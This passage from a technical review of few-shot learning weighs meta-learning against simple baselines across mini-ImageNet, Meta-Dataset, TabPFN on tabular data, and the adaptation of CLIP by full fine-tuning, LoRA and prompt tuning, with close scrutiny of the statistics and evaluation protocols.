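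If that is right, episodic training should help more when the novel classes resemble the base classes. They tested this on tieredImageNet, which normally keeps broad categories in separate splits, by shuffling its classes so that every split contained a mix of categories. These are 1-shot scores on novel classes.

| Base classes | Categories | Before episodic stage | After episodic stage | Gain |
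|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | separate | 56.91 | 58.44 | 1.53 |
| 64 | mixed | 61.64 | 65.88 | 4.24 |
| 351 | separate | 68.76 | 69.52 | 0.76 |
| 351 | mixed | 77.67 | 80.48 | 2.81 |

The gain was larger with mixed categories for both sizes of training set, as the explanation predicts. It was smaller with more base classes, perhaps because whole-classification training on many classes already produces features that transfer well.

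The distance measure mattered as much as episodic training. At 1-shot on mini-ImageNet, the episodic stage added 3.9 points with squared Euclidean distance and 2.75 with cosine similarity. Switching the baseline from squared Euclidean distance to cosine similarity added 4.3 points with no further training. Comparing Meta-Baseline, which uses cosine similarity, with a baseline that used Euclidean distance would therefore have made the gain from episodic training look like seven points instead of less than three.

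### Choosing training and adaptation separately

All these experiments changed one method at a time. Luo and colleagues split every method into a training algorithm, which produces a backbone, and an adaptation algorithm, which turns the backbone and a support set into a classifier. They paired each of 25 trained backbones with every compatible adaptation algorithm and tested the pairs on 5-way 5-shot tasks from nine Meta-Dataset collections. The table gives part of the results, with confidence intervals of about 0.4 points.

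| Training algorithm | Training data and backbone | Nearest centroid | Logistic regression | Fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Networks | mini-ImageNet, ResNet-12 | 58.91 | 58.99 | 67.93 |
| Prototypical Networks | mini-ImageNet, ResNet-12 | 63.71 | 64.46 | 74.23 |
| MetaOptNet | mini-ImageNet, ResNet-12 | 65.81 | 66.03 | 74.96 |
| whole-classification | mini-ImageNet, ResNet-12 | 66.96 | 67.14 | 74.89 |
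| Meta-Baseline | mini-ImageNet, ResNet-12 | 67.28 | 67.56 | 75.04 |
| Prototypical Networks | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 68.40 | 68.87 | 78.42 |
| whole-classification | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 78.96 | 79.57 | 84.92 |

Luo and colleagues call the two kinds of algorithm uncorrelated if changing the algorithm of one kind never changes how those of the other kind rank, apart from differences within the confidence intervals. If they are uncorrelated, a researcher could find the best backbone using any one classifier and the best classifier using any one backbone, then combine the two. Testing 25 backbones and 8 classifiers would take about 32 experiments instead of 200.

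In these results, testing a backbone with the classifier it was trained with did not improve accuracy, although Vinyals and colleagues had argued that training and test conditions must match. The Matching Networks backbone scored 55.62% with its own classifier and 58.91% with nearest centroid. The MetaOptNet backbone scored 63.94% with its own support vector machine and 65.81% with nearest centroid.

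Luo and colleagues conclude that the two choices are independent, but their results contain an exception. With nearest centroid, the Prototypical Network trained on ImageNet scored 68.40% and FEAT's backbone scored 69.06%. Fine-tuning reversed the order, with scores of 78.42% and 76.83% respectively. Two other backbones trained on mini-ImageNet show a similar reversal. The rule is therefore a good guide for narrowing the options, but a researcher should still test the leading combinations.

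It also applies only to methods whose training produces nothing but a backbone. Luo and colleagues left out methods that also learn parameters for adaptation, such as TADAM, because other methods cannot use those parameters. Training and adaptation seem most likely to be closely linked in the excluded methods.

With the classifier fixed to nearest centroid, Luo and colleagues could study what makes a backbone good. They trained ResNet-18 networks on varying portions of ImageNet. Adding images to each class soon stopped helping, but adding classes steadily reduced the error, following a power law. This held for both whole-classification training and Prototypical Networks. The two methods were about equally accurate with little training data, but whole-classification training became more accurate than Prototypical Networks as the data grew. Luo and colleagues suspected that separating all the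 classes at once forces a network to make finer distinctions than separating a few at a time. This agrees with the gain Tian and colleagues found from merging the training tasks.

### Where good features are not enough

The evidence that fixed features are sufficient comes largely from mini-ImageNet. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet-12 on mini-ImageNet by whole-classification. Full fine-tuning of this network beat logistic regression on its fixed features by only 0.8 points on 5-way 5-shot tasks from mini-ImageNet, but by 7.8 points on tasks of the same size from Meta-Dataset. The network and the number of labelled images were the same, so the difference came from the kind of image. Fine-tuning also gained more from larger support sets, and Meta-Dataset's own episodes have about 90 to 425 support images on average, compared with 5 or 25 in mini-ImageNet.

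Fine-tuning can also compensate for weaker features. In the Meta-Dataset results, Prototypical Networks and whole-classification training with a ResNet-12 differed by 3.3 points with a nearest-centroid classifier but by 0.7 after fine-tuning.

MAML's reuse of features also depends on the task and the algorithm. *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021) reports that MAML changes its features substantially when all its training tasks require it. *BOIL* (2020) reversed ANIL's design by freezing the last layer during adaptation and changing only the earlier ones, and it beat MAML when the test images came from a different dataset. *Meta-ticket* (2022) suggests, based on the BOIL result, that feature reuse may be a poor strategy for unfamiliar tasks. ANIL's tie with MAML therefore shows that feature reuse is enough on mini-ImageNet, but rapid learning might improve accuracy on a benchmark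 whose tasks differ more.

More training data does not always produce better features for a task either. Luo and colleagues found that as they added ImageNet classes or images, error on Omniglot's handwritten characters and on skin lesions first fell and then rose. A Prototypical Network trained on Omniglot itself makes almost no errors on new characters, so the later rise reflects features that suit photographs better than characters.

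These ablations offer little evidence outside image classification. Raghu and colleagues tested ANIL on three simple reinforcement-learning problems, two with a simulated running robot and one with a point moving on a plane. ANIL did at least as well as MAML on all three, and on one its average reward was 363, compared with 170 for MAML. A gap that large suggests adapting every layer made learning harder on that problem, but three simple problems are not enough to show that feature reuse is enough for reinforcement learning in general.

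## When meta-learning wins, and what a tie does not show

One clear win for meta-learning in a fair comparison is enough to disprove the claim that whole-classification training always matches it. Miranda and colleagues looked for such wins in 2023 and found several. On photographs of birds, for example, MAML beat an ordinarily trained network by seven percentage points. Tian and colleagues had never claimed that their baseline always matches meta-learning. They wrote that it does not negate recent progress in meta-learning, which is "much broader than just few-shot classification", and that methods like MAML may still be preferable elsewhere, such as in reinforcement learning.

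### Pre-training against MAML

Miranda and colleagues compared MAML with what they call pre-training, the method of Tian and colleagues, which uses whole-classification training followed by logistic regression on fixed features. In each comparison, both methods used the same network and optimiser and trained until the training loss levelled off. Most of the networks were ResNet-12s. Training a ResNet-50 on Meta-Dataset took about a month. At test time, MAML took five or ten gradient steps on each support set. On some benchmarks they ran both full MAML and the first-order version, which drops the second derivatives.

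They count 21 benchmarks, and their main results cover 20 image datasets. They also found no significant difference between the two kinds of training for GPT-2, an early large language model, on web text.

### The diversity coefficient

Miranda and colleagues suspected that the winner depends on how much the tasks in a benchmark differ from one another, which they measured with a diversity coefficient.

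1. Draw a task from the benchmark. Take a fixed network, here a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet, and fit its last layer to the task.
2. For each weight wⱼ of the network, average (∂ log p(y | x)/∂wⱼ)² over the task's images x, with labels y drawn from the network's own predictions. The averages form a vector F, which is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. An entry is large if a small change to that weight would change the predictions a lot.
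3. Repeat this for many tasks and average the cosine distance between pairs of vectors:

diversity = E[1 − F₁·F₂ / (‖F₁‖ ‖F₂‖)].

Two tasks that depend on the same weights have a distance near zero. CIFAR-FS has the lowest diversity of the 20 benchmarks, at 0.106, and mini-ImageNet has 0.119. A benchmark that combines mini-ImageNet with the handwritten characters of Omniglot has the highest, at 0.188. Miranda and colleagues set the line between low and high diversity at 0.146, roughly the average.

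### Small averages, large differences

The table counts each combination of benchmark, network and number of MAML steps as one comparison. Effect sizes are values of Cohen's d.

| Diversity | Pre-training ahead | MAML ahead | No difference | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low (11 benchmarks) | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.09 in favour of pre-training |
| high (9 benchmarks) | 6 | 18 | 18 | 0.105 in favour of MAML |

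Both averages are well below 0.2, the usual value for a small effect, but the low-diversity average is small because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. The results below are for full MAML with ten steps, in order of diversity. A positive effect size means that pre-training did better.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pre-training | MAML | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 0.106 | 75.3 | 80.9 | −0.63 |
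| FC100 | 0.107 | 43.2 | 48.9 | −0.64 |
| Aircraft | 0.110 | 57.6 | 66.7 | −0.91 |
| mini-ImageNet | 0.119 | 72.1 | 73.2 | −0.13 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.120 | 78.5 | 85.7 | −1.04 |
| tieredImageNet | 0.124 | 79.1 | 69.5 | 0.77 |
| Delaunay (abstract art) | 0.128 | 73.4 | 66.5 | 0.79 |
| Textures | 0.129 | 60.0 | 51.9 | 1.02 |
| Flowers | 0.138 | 92.1 | 89.9 | 0.47 |

On seven of these nine benchmarks, the choice of method changes accuracy by more than five points, even though the averages are almost the same. The number of gradient steps also affects the comparison. On tieredImageNet, MAML scored 77.1% with five steps and 69.5% with ten, so most of pre-training's lead there comes from the extra steps. On mini-ImageNet, pre-training was ahead of MAML with five steps and behind it with ten.

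The order of the results also contradicts the proposed explanation. If diversity favoured MAML, pre-training should do best on the least diverse benchmarks, but MAML won on the five least diverse and lost on the other four. With first-order MAML, which has results for all eleven low-diversity benchmarks, the rank correlation between diversity and pre-training's lead is about 0.55. Eleven benchmarks are too few to establish that pre-training's lead grows with diversity, but they give no support to the claim that it shrinks.

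### The dividing line and the one-point threshold

No benchmark has a diversity between 0.141 and 0.167, so moving the dividing line from 0.146 to anywhere else in that range would not change the two groups. But 0.146 means little by itself, because diversity values depend on the network used to measure them. With a ResNet-34 instead of a ResNet-18, all the values fall, and three of the nine high-diversity benchmarks drop below 0.146.

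More seriously, every benchmark in the high-diversity group contains Omniglot, alone or mixed with photographs, and no benchmark in the low-diversity group does. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of including handwritten characters. A diverse benchmark made only of photographs would be a better test.

The high-diversity average also depends heavily on one dataset. Of the 42 comparisons, 18 use a mixture of mini-ImageNet, CIFAR-FS, Omniglot and Delaunay, mostly with small networks of different widths. The published average leaves out the 18 comparisons that ended in "no difference". Including them reduces MAML's average advantage from 0.105 to about 0.035.

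Those verdicts come from the rule that a method wins only if the effect size exceeds the equivalent of one percentage point. Written out, the rule is

|difference| / s > 0.01 / s,

where s is the spread between episodes. The spread cancels, so the rule only checks whether the two accuracies differ by more than one point. On Omniglot, full MAML with five steps scored 98.5% and pre-training 99.4%. The effect size was 0.58, larger than most in the study, because accuracy near 100% hardly varies between episodes. The rule still counts this as no difference, since the gap is 0.9 points.

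On the mixed benchmarks, a one-point gap is often smaller than the sampling error. For five of them, Miranda and colleagues also compared confidence intervals, which extended about two points either side of each score. MAML won six of the ten comparisons by the one-point rule, pre-training won two, and two were undecided. By the intervals, MAML won two and the other eight were undecided. Chance in training also affects the scores. Across four comparisons on Meta-Dataset with different random seeds, pre-training scored between 75.0% and 77.5%, and MAML with ten steps between 76.8% and 77.6%.

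Equal settings may also have hurt pre-training's results. On textures and on one mixed benchmark, the pre-trained network's validation loss rose during training while MAML's stayed roughly level. Miranda and colleagues took this as a sign that MAML overfits less. The rising loss also suggests that pre-training might have done better if it had stopped earlier. In the *Meta-Baseline* experiments, whole-classification training had improved with fewer passes over the data and with a new recipe that replaced Adam, the optimiser most of the networks here used.

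The evidence that diversity decides the winner is therefore weak. The individual wins are better evidence that pre-training does not always match meta-learning. Both versions of MAML led on CIFAR-FS, FC100, aircraft and birds, with both numbers of steps. The result on birds agrees with the 2019 comparison by Chen and colleagues, in which two other meta-learning methods kept a lead on CUB with a deep network.

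### What a tie leaves open

Two methods that tie in accuracy can still differ in memory use and speed. Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that MAML needs more memory in training than pre-training does, which makes it hard to use with large models. At test time meta-learning can have the advantage, since a Prototypical Network is much faster than fine-tuning a whole backbone. Miranda and colleagues suggest meta-learning for devices with limited resources that must learn many different tasks from little data, and fine-tuning for a single type of task with plenty of data and computing power. Meta-learning does not have this speed advantage over a nearest-centroid baseline, which is just as fast as a Prototypical Network.

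A tie on the standard benchmarks also leaves open what happens when the tasks cannot be merged. Tian and colleagues attributed their baseline's success partly to the fact that classes in these benchmarks are mutually exclusive, even between tasks, which makes merging possible. An inequality from *The Role of Global Labels in Few-Shot Classification* helps to explain why solving the merged problem prepares a network for the small ones. If sₖ is the network's score for class k and y is the correct class, then

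−log(exp(s_y) / Σ over all classes exp(sₖ)) ≥ −log(exp(s_y) / Σ over the episode's classes exp(sₖ)),

because the sum on the left has more positive terms. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 50% among 64 classes gives it at least 50% among any five that include it. Lowering the loss on the merged problem therefore lowers an upper limit on the loss in small tasks. The inequality holds only if both sides use the same features and output weights, so it cannot rank a pre-trained network against one trained with MAML.

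In the shopping tasks that Setlur and colleagues built, one shopper may like a shoe that another dislikes, so merging the tasks would give the same photograph contradictory labels. A researcher could still train a backbone on the photographs without labels, as Tian and colleagues did in one experiment, but each shopper's classifier would have to learn that person's taste from only a few examples. A baseline's tie with meta-learning on mini-ImageNet is no evidence of how well that would work.

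Reinforcement learning is even further from the baseline's conditions, because there may be no labelled classes to train a backbone on. A simple baseline for these problems would need a different design, and we cannot predict from the image results how it would compare with MAML.

A tie may also mean that the benchmark is too easy. On Omniglot, pre-training and first-order MAML with five steps both scored 99.3%, so even a large difference in how well they learn would hardly show in the scores.

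### Small tables and TabPFN

Merging also does not work for tables of data, such as patient records or loan applications, because the columns of one table often have no counterpart in another. Methods based on decision trees, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, had long been the strongest for this kind of data. In 2025, Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a network trained on millions of artificial tables, predicted more accurately than such methods on small datasets.

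TabPFN's training resembles episodic training, with each artificial table as a separate task. The network takes in a new table's labelled rows and the rows to be predicted, and outputs predictions in a single pass without changing its weights. A conventional method has to be trained, and usually tuned, on each table separately.

*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) summarises the *Nature* comparison, whose baselines included XGBoost and several neural networks designed for tables. TabPFN led the strongest baselines by about 0.13 to 0.19 in normalised AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Normalising rescales it within each dataset so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, which means the raw lead can be much smaller. If the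 methods' raw AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.90 on one dataset, a normalised lead of 0.13 would be a raw lead of less than 0.01.

Later tests support the result for small tables. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates. They tried 200 random settings for most of the conventional methods and combined the resulting models into ensembles. TabPFN's second version led by a large margin on the 33 datasets within its limits of 10,000 training rows and 500 columns. With tuning and ensembling, it also beat AutoGluon, which combines many kinds of model and had four hours to train. Two of the researchers had helped to develop TabPFN, so the test was not fully independent.

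The developers report further gains. According to *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), a single pass of the network beat three tree-based methods, each tuned for an hour, on an internal benchmark of datasets with up to 50,000 rows. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that a version with extra computation at prediction time leads every other type of model on TabArena by more than 200 Elo points. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 76% of pairwise comparisons, regardless of margin. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that a rival network using the same approach achieved a better average rank on the TALENT benchmark than the best version of TabPFN-2.5 (4.66 against 5.11).

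Tests by outside groups have had mixed results. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets about loan defaults and 27 methods on 7 datasets about the size of losses. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 had the best average results on both problems. They gained most where data were scarce or defaults were rare, and neither needed tuning.

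Shaktah and colleagues compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve tuned conventional methods on twelve clinical tasks. The best conventional method had a higher AUROC in ten, mostly by less than 0.02. They picked that method separately for each task by its score on the test data, which gave the conventional side an advantage. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the training patients while keeping the test patients fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test patients. The two sides were nearly tied in AUROC, but TabPFN's median running time was 5.5 times as long, even though it ran on a graphics processor and the others did not. In the 21 earlier clinical comparisons that Shaktah and colleagues list, TabPFN did best in seven, conventional methods did best in seven, and the result depended on the task in the other seven.

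TabPFN does worse when new data differ from the training data. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tested it on nine datasets of this kind, and XGBoost was more accurate both when the inputs changed and when their relation to the labels changed.

The broadest test is *Beyond IID* (2026), which covers 142 datasets. TabPFN-type networks significantly outperformed all other methods on half the datasets and matched the best on another 20%. They clearly lost on 42 datasets. Once the analysis accounted for overlapping dataset properties, only two properties predicted a worse rank for these networks: more than 100,000 training rows, and grouped data. In a grouped test, all rows from one source, such as a hospital, are either in the training set or in the test set, so the model must predict for sources it has never seen. The benchmark prepared grouped data in a way that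 put TabPFN-2.6 at a disadvantage, so its losses there may be overstated. Several of the researchers work at Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, so the unfavourable findings are more credible.

TabPFN is stronger evidence for training across tasks than MAML's wins on images, because it has beaten carefully tuned baselines on many datasets, including in an outside group's test. These comparisons do not show how much of its accuracy comes from training across tasks, the type of network or the design of the artificial tables it was trained on. But without this training, the network could not make useful predictions.

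### Outcomes and the conclusions they permit

The table applies only if the comparison is fair and the interval is narrow enough to tell the outcomes apart. If the interval runs from a clear win to a clear loss, the test supports none of the table's conclusions. In the examples, one team trained both methods.

| Outcome for the baseline | Example | Conclusion it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
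| wins clearly | The plain Baseline leads MAML by 7.6 points on 5-shot mini-ImageNet with ResNet-34. | The new component is unnecessary for the higher score, and the baseline is the more accurate choice on this benchmark. | whether the component itself does harm, or another part of the new method is weak |
| ties within a margin set beforehand | SimpleShot scores 49.69% and a four-layer Prototypical Network 50.12% at 1-shot, with a margin of one point. | The component is unnecessary for this level of accuracy, so cost can decide between the methods. | whether the component helps on harder or different tasks |
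| loses narrowly | The same two methods score 66.92% and 68.51% at 5-shot. | The new method is slightly more accurate here, but most of its accuracy is available without the component. | whether the component causes the gap, which requires an ablation, and whether the gain is worth its cost |
| loses clearly | Pre-training trails MAML by 7.2 points on birds. | This baseline is not an adequate substitute on this benchmark. | whether the component causes the gap, and whether a stronger simple baseline would close it |

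## Repeating the check on large pre-trained models

Most few-shot image classification now starts from a large pre-trained model such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. New methods therefore differ in how they adapt the model to a few labelled images, not in how they train a backbone. Researchers have repeated the baseline check on these methods, with full fine-tuning as a baseline. It beat every specialised method in one large comparison and came within 1.3 points of the best in another, although several earlier papers had dismissed it as unsuitable for so few examples.

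### Adaptation methods and their baselines

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar feature vectors. It can therefore classify images with no labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The text encoder turns a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a lion", into a feature vector, and CLIP assigns a query image to the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without captions and has no text encoder, so it needs labelled examples to name a class.

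The baselines for an adaptation method are zero-shot use, a linear classifier (such as logistic regression) on fixed features, and full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight of the model.

The newer methods fall between these last two. Prompt tuning keeps the model's weights fixed and learns part of its input. CoOp, for example, replaces the words around the class name with vectors fitted to the support set, and MaPLe learns such vectors for both encoders. Adapters are small trainable layers added to a frozen model. Low-rank updates, known as LoRA, keep a weight matrix W of size d × e fixed and add a product BA, where B is d × r and A is r × e. This leaves r(d + e) numbers to train instead of de, which is fewer when r is small.

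Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, calculated that LoRA with r = 2 trains 0.49 million parameters for a medium-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16, compared with 122.7 million for full fine-tuning. But LoRA saves little time, because each training step still passes through the whole network. On a dataset of 397 kinds of scene with 16 images each, LoRA took 19 minutes and full fine-tuning took 20. CoOp took 78 minutes, and the linear classifier LP++ took two.

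### Sampling noise and unstable settings

The broadest comparison uses FewTrans, a benchmark that Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*. They first examined how reliable the usual comparisons were. Earlier papers often averaged over only one to three random support sets, so few that a new random seed could reverse the ranking of two methods. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a small DINOv2 model on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images showing ten kinds of land use, the 95% interval for accuracy on a single 1-shot task ran from under 50% to over 80%.

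The best settings varied too. Across ten 1-shot tasks from EuroSAT, the best number of passes through the data ranged from 15 to 40, the best learning rate for the backbone varied 25-fold, and the best rate for the final layer varied 20-fold. Some of this variation is probably noise, since neighbouring settings can score almost the same on one task. But on a single task, accuracy ranged from about 20% to over 60% depending on the learning rates. The settings with the best average accuracy also differed between datasets, with the number of passes ranging from 10 for human actions to 50 for plant diseases.

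FewTrans reduces the sampling noise by drawing 600 tasks from each of ten datasets:

- sketches of ImageNet classes, and the quick drawings of Quick Draw
- textures, CIFAR-100, flowers, fungi and aircraft
- human actions, satellite images and plant diseases

Luo and colleagues chose these datasets from more than 40 candidates. They dropped datasets without usable class names, near-duplicates, datasets where current models already score near the maximum, and one with many wrong labels. Tasks usually have 2 to 15 classes and at most ten labelled images per class, and the number of images varies between classes. Every method gets the same tasks in the same order, which allows paired comparisons.

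### Tuning without a validation set

Researchers have usually chosen settings using a large set of labelled validation images from the test dataset. Someone with only five labelled images per class has no such set, and anyone who had one could train on it instead.

*LAMP* (2026) shows how much can depend on those extra labels. On EuroSAT, this method for adapting CLIP beat its own baseline by 5.3 points with one backbone and 6.7 with another. Each task had four training images per class, but the validation set had 540 per class. With one validation image per class, the search for settings fell back on the baseline in 19 of 20 cases.

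Cross-validation tunes a method by repeatedly holding out part of the support set, so it needs no additional labels. It is impossible with one image per class, and with only a few it tunes the method for a smaller support set than the one the method will eventually use. Luo and colleagues found that five-fold cross-validation gave lower accuracy than the settings with the best average accuracy on the dataset, especially with few examples.

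Their alternative is to avoid choosing. They fine-tune the model separately with each of N settings and average the resulting class scores:

S(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ(x),

where gᵢ(x) holds the scores for image x under setting i. The class with the highest average is the prediction. The settings form a grid around values chosen on a separate dataset, with learning rates up to five times higher and lower. The implementation details give 27 settings for vision-only models and 15 for CLIP, although another passage gives nine for every method.

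In a 1-shot test on EuroSAT, nine settings scored between 42.5% and 71.0%, with a mean of 60.0%. Averaging their predictions gave 70.2%, almost as good as the best setting, which a user could not have identified in advance.

Other researchers have tried different solutions. *Project and Mix* (2026) tunes the rival methods once on ImageNet, keeps those settings for 14 datasets, and sets its own method's mixing weights by rule. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) proposes a score for choosing settings and stopping points. The paper uses test images to choose the stopping point for rival methods that need a validation set, which gives those rivals an advantage.

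### Whether averaging favours some methods

Averaging the predictions gave 63.4% on aircraft, compared with 61.9% for the best of the nine settings, so averaging does more than replace tuning. It turns each method into an ensemble, which gains most when its members make different mistakes, so a method whose predictions barely change between settings benefits less. Because the formula averages raw scores, settings that produce larger scores also carry more weight.

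Luo and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the procedure is fair. Methods that were more sensitive to their settings tended to score further below the result from their best single setting, with a correlation of 0.38. Luo and colleagues consider this penalty appropriate because a user without validation data would run the same risk. Accuracy also stayed about the same when they spaced the learning rates 3, 5 or 10 times apart.

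With a correlation of 0.38, sensitivity accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the penalty. Stable accuracy across grids is more reassuring, but a method could still gain from averaging on every grid. A more direct test would rank the methods again with one setting each, chosen on the separate dataset. Averaging also has a practical drawback, since a user who wants the reported accuracy has to train and run every version.

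### Results on FewTrans

Luo and colleagues ran two tests on CLIP. In one, they adapted the model to labelled images and tested it on new images of the same classes. In the other, they tested the adapted model on different classes, which it had to recognise from their names alone. The table gives average accuracy over the ten datasets.

| Method | Same classes | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| zero-shot CLIP | 69.1 | 69.3 |
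| CoOp | 80.1 | 66.8 |
| MaPLe | 81.1 | 68.1 |
| KgCoOp | 81.2 | 68.7 |
| CoCoOp | 81.5 | 64.4 |
| fine-tuning both encoders | 82.7 | 71.3 |
| fine-tuning the image encoder | 82.9 | 70.6 |
| fine-tuning the text encoder | 83.8 | 71.2 |

All six prompt-tuning methods tested, including the four in the table, beat zero-shot CLIP by at least 11 points on average on the classes they had trained on. On classes they had not trained on, all six averaged worse than zero-shot CLIP. Every form of fine-tuning beat them on both averages. Luo and colleagues concluded that the field was not making progress on adapting CLIP from a few examples. That conclusion is too strong for individual datasets. On the EuroSAT classes not used in training, for example, MaPLe scored 77.1% and fine-tuning both encoders scored 72.3%.

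With CLIP's image encoder alone, the newer methods did better. A linear classifier averaged 77.2% and full fine-tuning 81.0%, while seven methods that train only a small number of weights scored between 81.2% and 82.3%. A linear classifier on fixed features was therefore not enough on these tasks. The best of the seven methods, TSA, also beat full fine-tuning on fungi by 64.5% to 58.9%, a gap well outside the margins of error.

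The choice of pre-trained model mattered more than the choice among these methods. With full fine-tuning, five modern models trained on about a million ImageNet images averaged between 77.4% and 78.0%, while the larger DINOv2 model averaged 85.3% and CLIP averaged 82.7%. But no model was best on every dataset. CLIP beat this DINOv2 model by 8.5 points on aircraft and lost to it by 20 on fungi, where many class names are rare Latin terms that give the text encoder little information.

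### Full fine-tuning against LoRA

Luo and colleagues also ran paired tests of full fine-tuning against LoRA, which they describe as covering 6,000 tasks. LoRA averaged 77.66% and full fine-tuning 76.81%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 9 × 10⁻⁷) but small, with an effect size of 0.22. LoRA scored higher on nine datasets, significantly so on four. Later in the paper, they write that full fine-tuning consistently outperforms methods of this kind, which contradicts both this test and the vision-only averages.

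The number of tasks is also doubtful. In a paired test, the statistic is t = d√n, where d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of tasks. On textures, the paper reports d = 0.28 and p = 0.056. With 600 tasks, t would be 6.9 and p far below 0.001. The p-values reported for this and the other datasets fit about 50 tasks each. Full fine-tuning's score on aircraft, 63.39%, also matches a 50-task average reported elsewhere in the paper. If the test covered only about 500 tasks in total, LoRA's small average lead is still significant, but the six non-significant results are weaker evidence that the methods tie.

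Luo and colleagues argue that full fine-tuning succeeds because it changes the model very little, which keeps it close to a good starting point and avoids overfitting. Full fine-tuning moved the weights of each block of the network by a distance of 0.01 to 0.07, compared with 0.4 to 1.0 for LoRA. But LoRA still scored slightly higher, so small changes cannot be the whole explanation.

### When fine-tuning fails

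If full fine-tuning works, earlier researchers' poor results with it need explaining. Mrabah and colleagues tested full fine-tuning on 11 datasets with three sizes of CLIP and two optimisers, both at a learning rate of 0.0001. The average accuracies for ViT-B/16 are below.

| Method | 1-shot | 16-shot |
|---|---|---|
| zero-shot CLIP | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| full fine-tuning with Adam | 10.3 | 31.1 |
| full fine-tuning with SGD | 72.8 | 83.0 |

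With Adam, fine-tuning destroyed most of what CLIP could do. Apart from small corrections, Adam changes each weight by −ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. Mrabah and colleagues found that v is too small when it is estimated from only a few images, which makes the steps too large. On three datasets, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as SGD's.

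They then reduced Adam's learning rate so that its first step matched SGD's. This raised Adam's average accuracy across six datasets from 14.5% to 76.0%, slightly above SGD's 74.9%. Lower learning rates and a gradual warm-up also worked. The failure therefore came from the size of Adam's steps rather than from Adam itself. Step size can also explain why Adam worked in FewTrans, where the best learning rates for the backbone in the DINOv2 experiments were 2 to 100 times lower than 0.0001.

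Fine-tuning with SGD beat LoRA, CoOp, LP++ and other methods on average for every model size and number of examples. For example, it scored 67.7% at 1-shot with the smallest model, compared with 63.4% for CoOp. But each method used one fixed configuration, so another method might have improved with better settings, as Adam did.

Researchers still leave these baselines out. *PhaseCLIP* (2026) compares its method for satellite images with zero-shot CLIP and seven adaptation methods, but not with full fine-tuning or a plain linear classifier. It also runs the competing methods with their authors' default settings, which may not suit satellite images.

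### Linear classifiers and the value of class names

A nearest-centroid classifier uses only the labelled images, so with CLIP it ignores the information in the class names. Many methods therefore blend the two. For class k, with image centroid cₖ and text vector tₖ, the blended prototype is

pₖ = λcₖ + (1 − λ)tₖ,

where λ sets how far to trust the images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, asked how well such a blend could do if a researcher chose λ perfectly. (This is a different group from the one behind *LibFewShot*.) They picked the best λ using the test labels, which no real user could do, and compared the blend with two linear classifiers that need no validation set. CLAP keeps the classifier's weights close to the text vectors, and LP++ calculates its step sizes from the data. The table gives averages over 45 combinations of dataset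 and model.

| Method | 1-shot | 2-shot | 4-shot | 8-shot | 16-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero-shot CLIP | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| nearest centroid | 40.9 | 52.5 | 61.5 | 67.6 | 71.3 |
| blend, λ chosen on test labels | 68.2 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| CLAP | 69.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| LP++ | 66.6 | 70.3 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 79.2 |

The nearest-centroid rule needed eight images per class to beat the class names alone, so it is too weak to be the only baseline for CLIP, even though it did well on mini-ImageNet. CLAP beat even the perfectly tuned blend by an average of 1.9 points (95% interval 0.9 to 3.0).

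Neither winner is a plain linear classifier, though. With at least four examples per class, ordinary logistic regression on CLIP features scored 2.2 points below the perfectly tuned blend, with an interval from −6.3 to 1.8. On features from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, it scored 7.2 points above the blend, although that comparison changes both the backbone and the classifier. Bensaid and colleagues found that elaborate methods gained little over a simple classifier given the same features. For CLIP, the results from Li and colleagues also support using the class names in the simple classifier.

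Li and colleagues also found that leave-one-out tuning works for λ. They held out one support image at a time and checked how well the others classified it. With as few as two images per class, the λ chosen this way scored within 0.8 points of the λ chosen on test labels. Luo and colleagues were more pessimistic about tuning on the support set, but they had to choose several settings for fine-tuning a whole network, whereas λ is a single number applied to fixed features.

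Validation labels can raise accuracy substantially even when they are used to choose only a single number. One classifier, which models the spread of each class's features, uses a weight to combine its scores with the zero-shot scores. At 2-shot, it scored 57.8% with a default weight, 64.6% with one chosen by leave-one-out, and 70.2% with one chosen on validation images. At 16-shot, the last two results differed by only half a point. A researcher who gives validation images to a new method but not to the baseline could therefore create a lead of more than five points at 2-shot.

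### Classes that CLIP has already seen

In the original benchmarks, researchers kept the novel classes out of the training data, but they cannot do this with CLIP because its training data are not public. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri, 2025) argues that CLIP was almost certainly trained on images of most test classes, so a high score may reflect what it learned in pre-training rather than an ability to learn a new class from a few examples.

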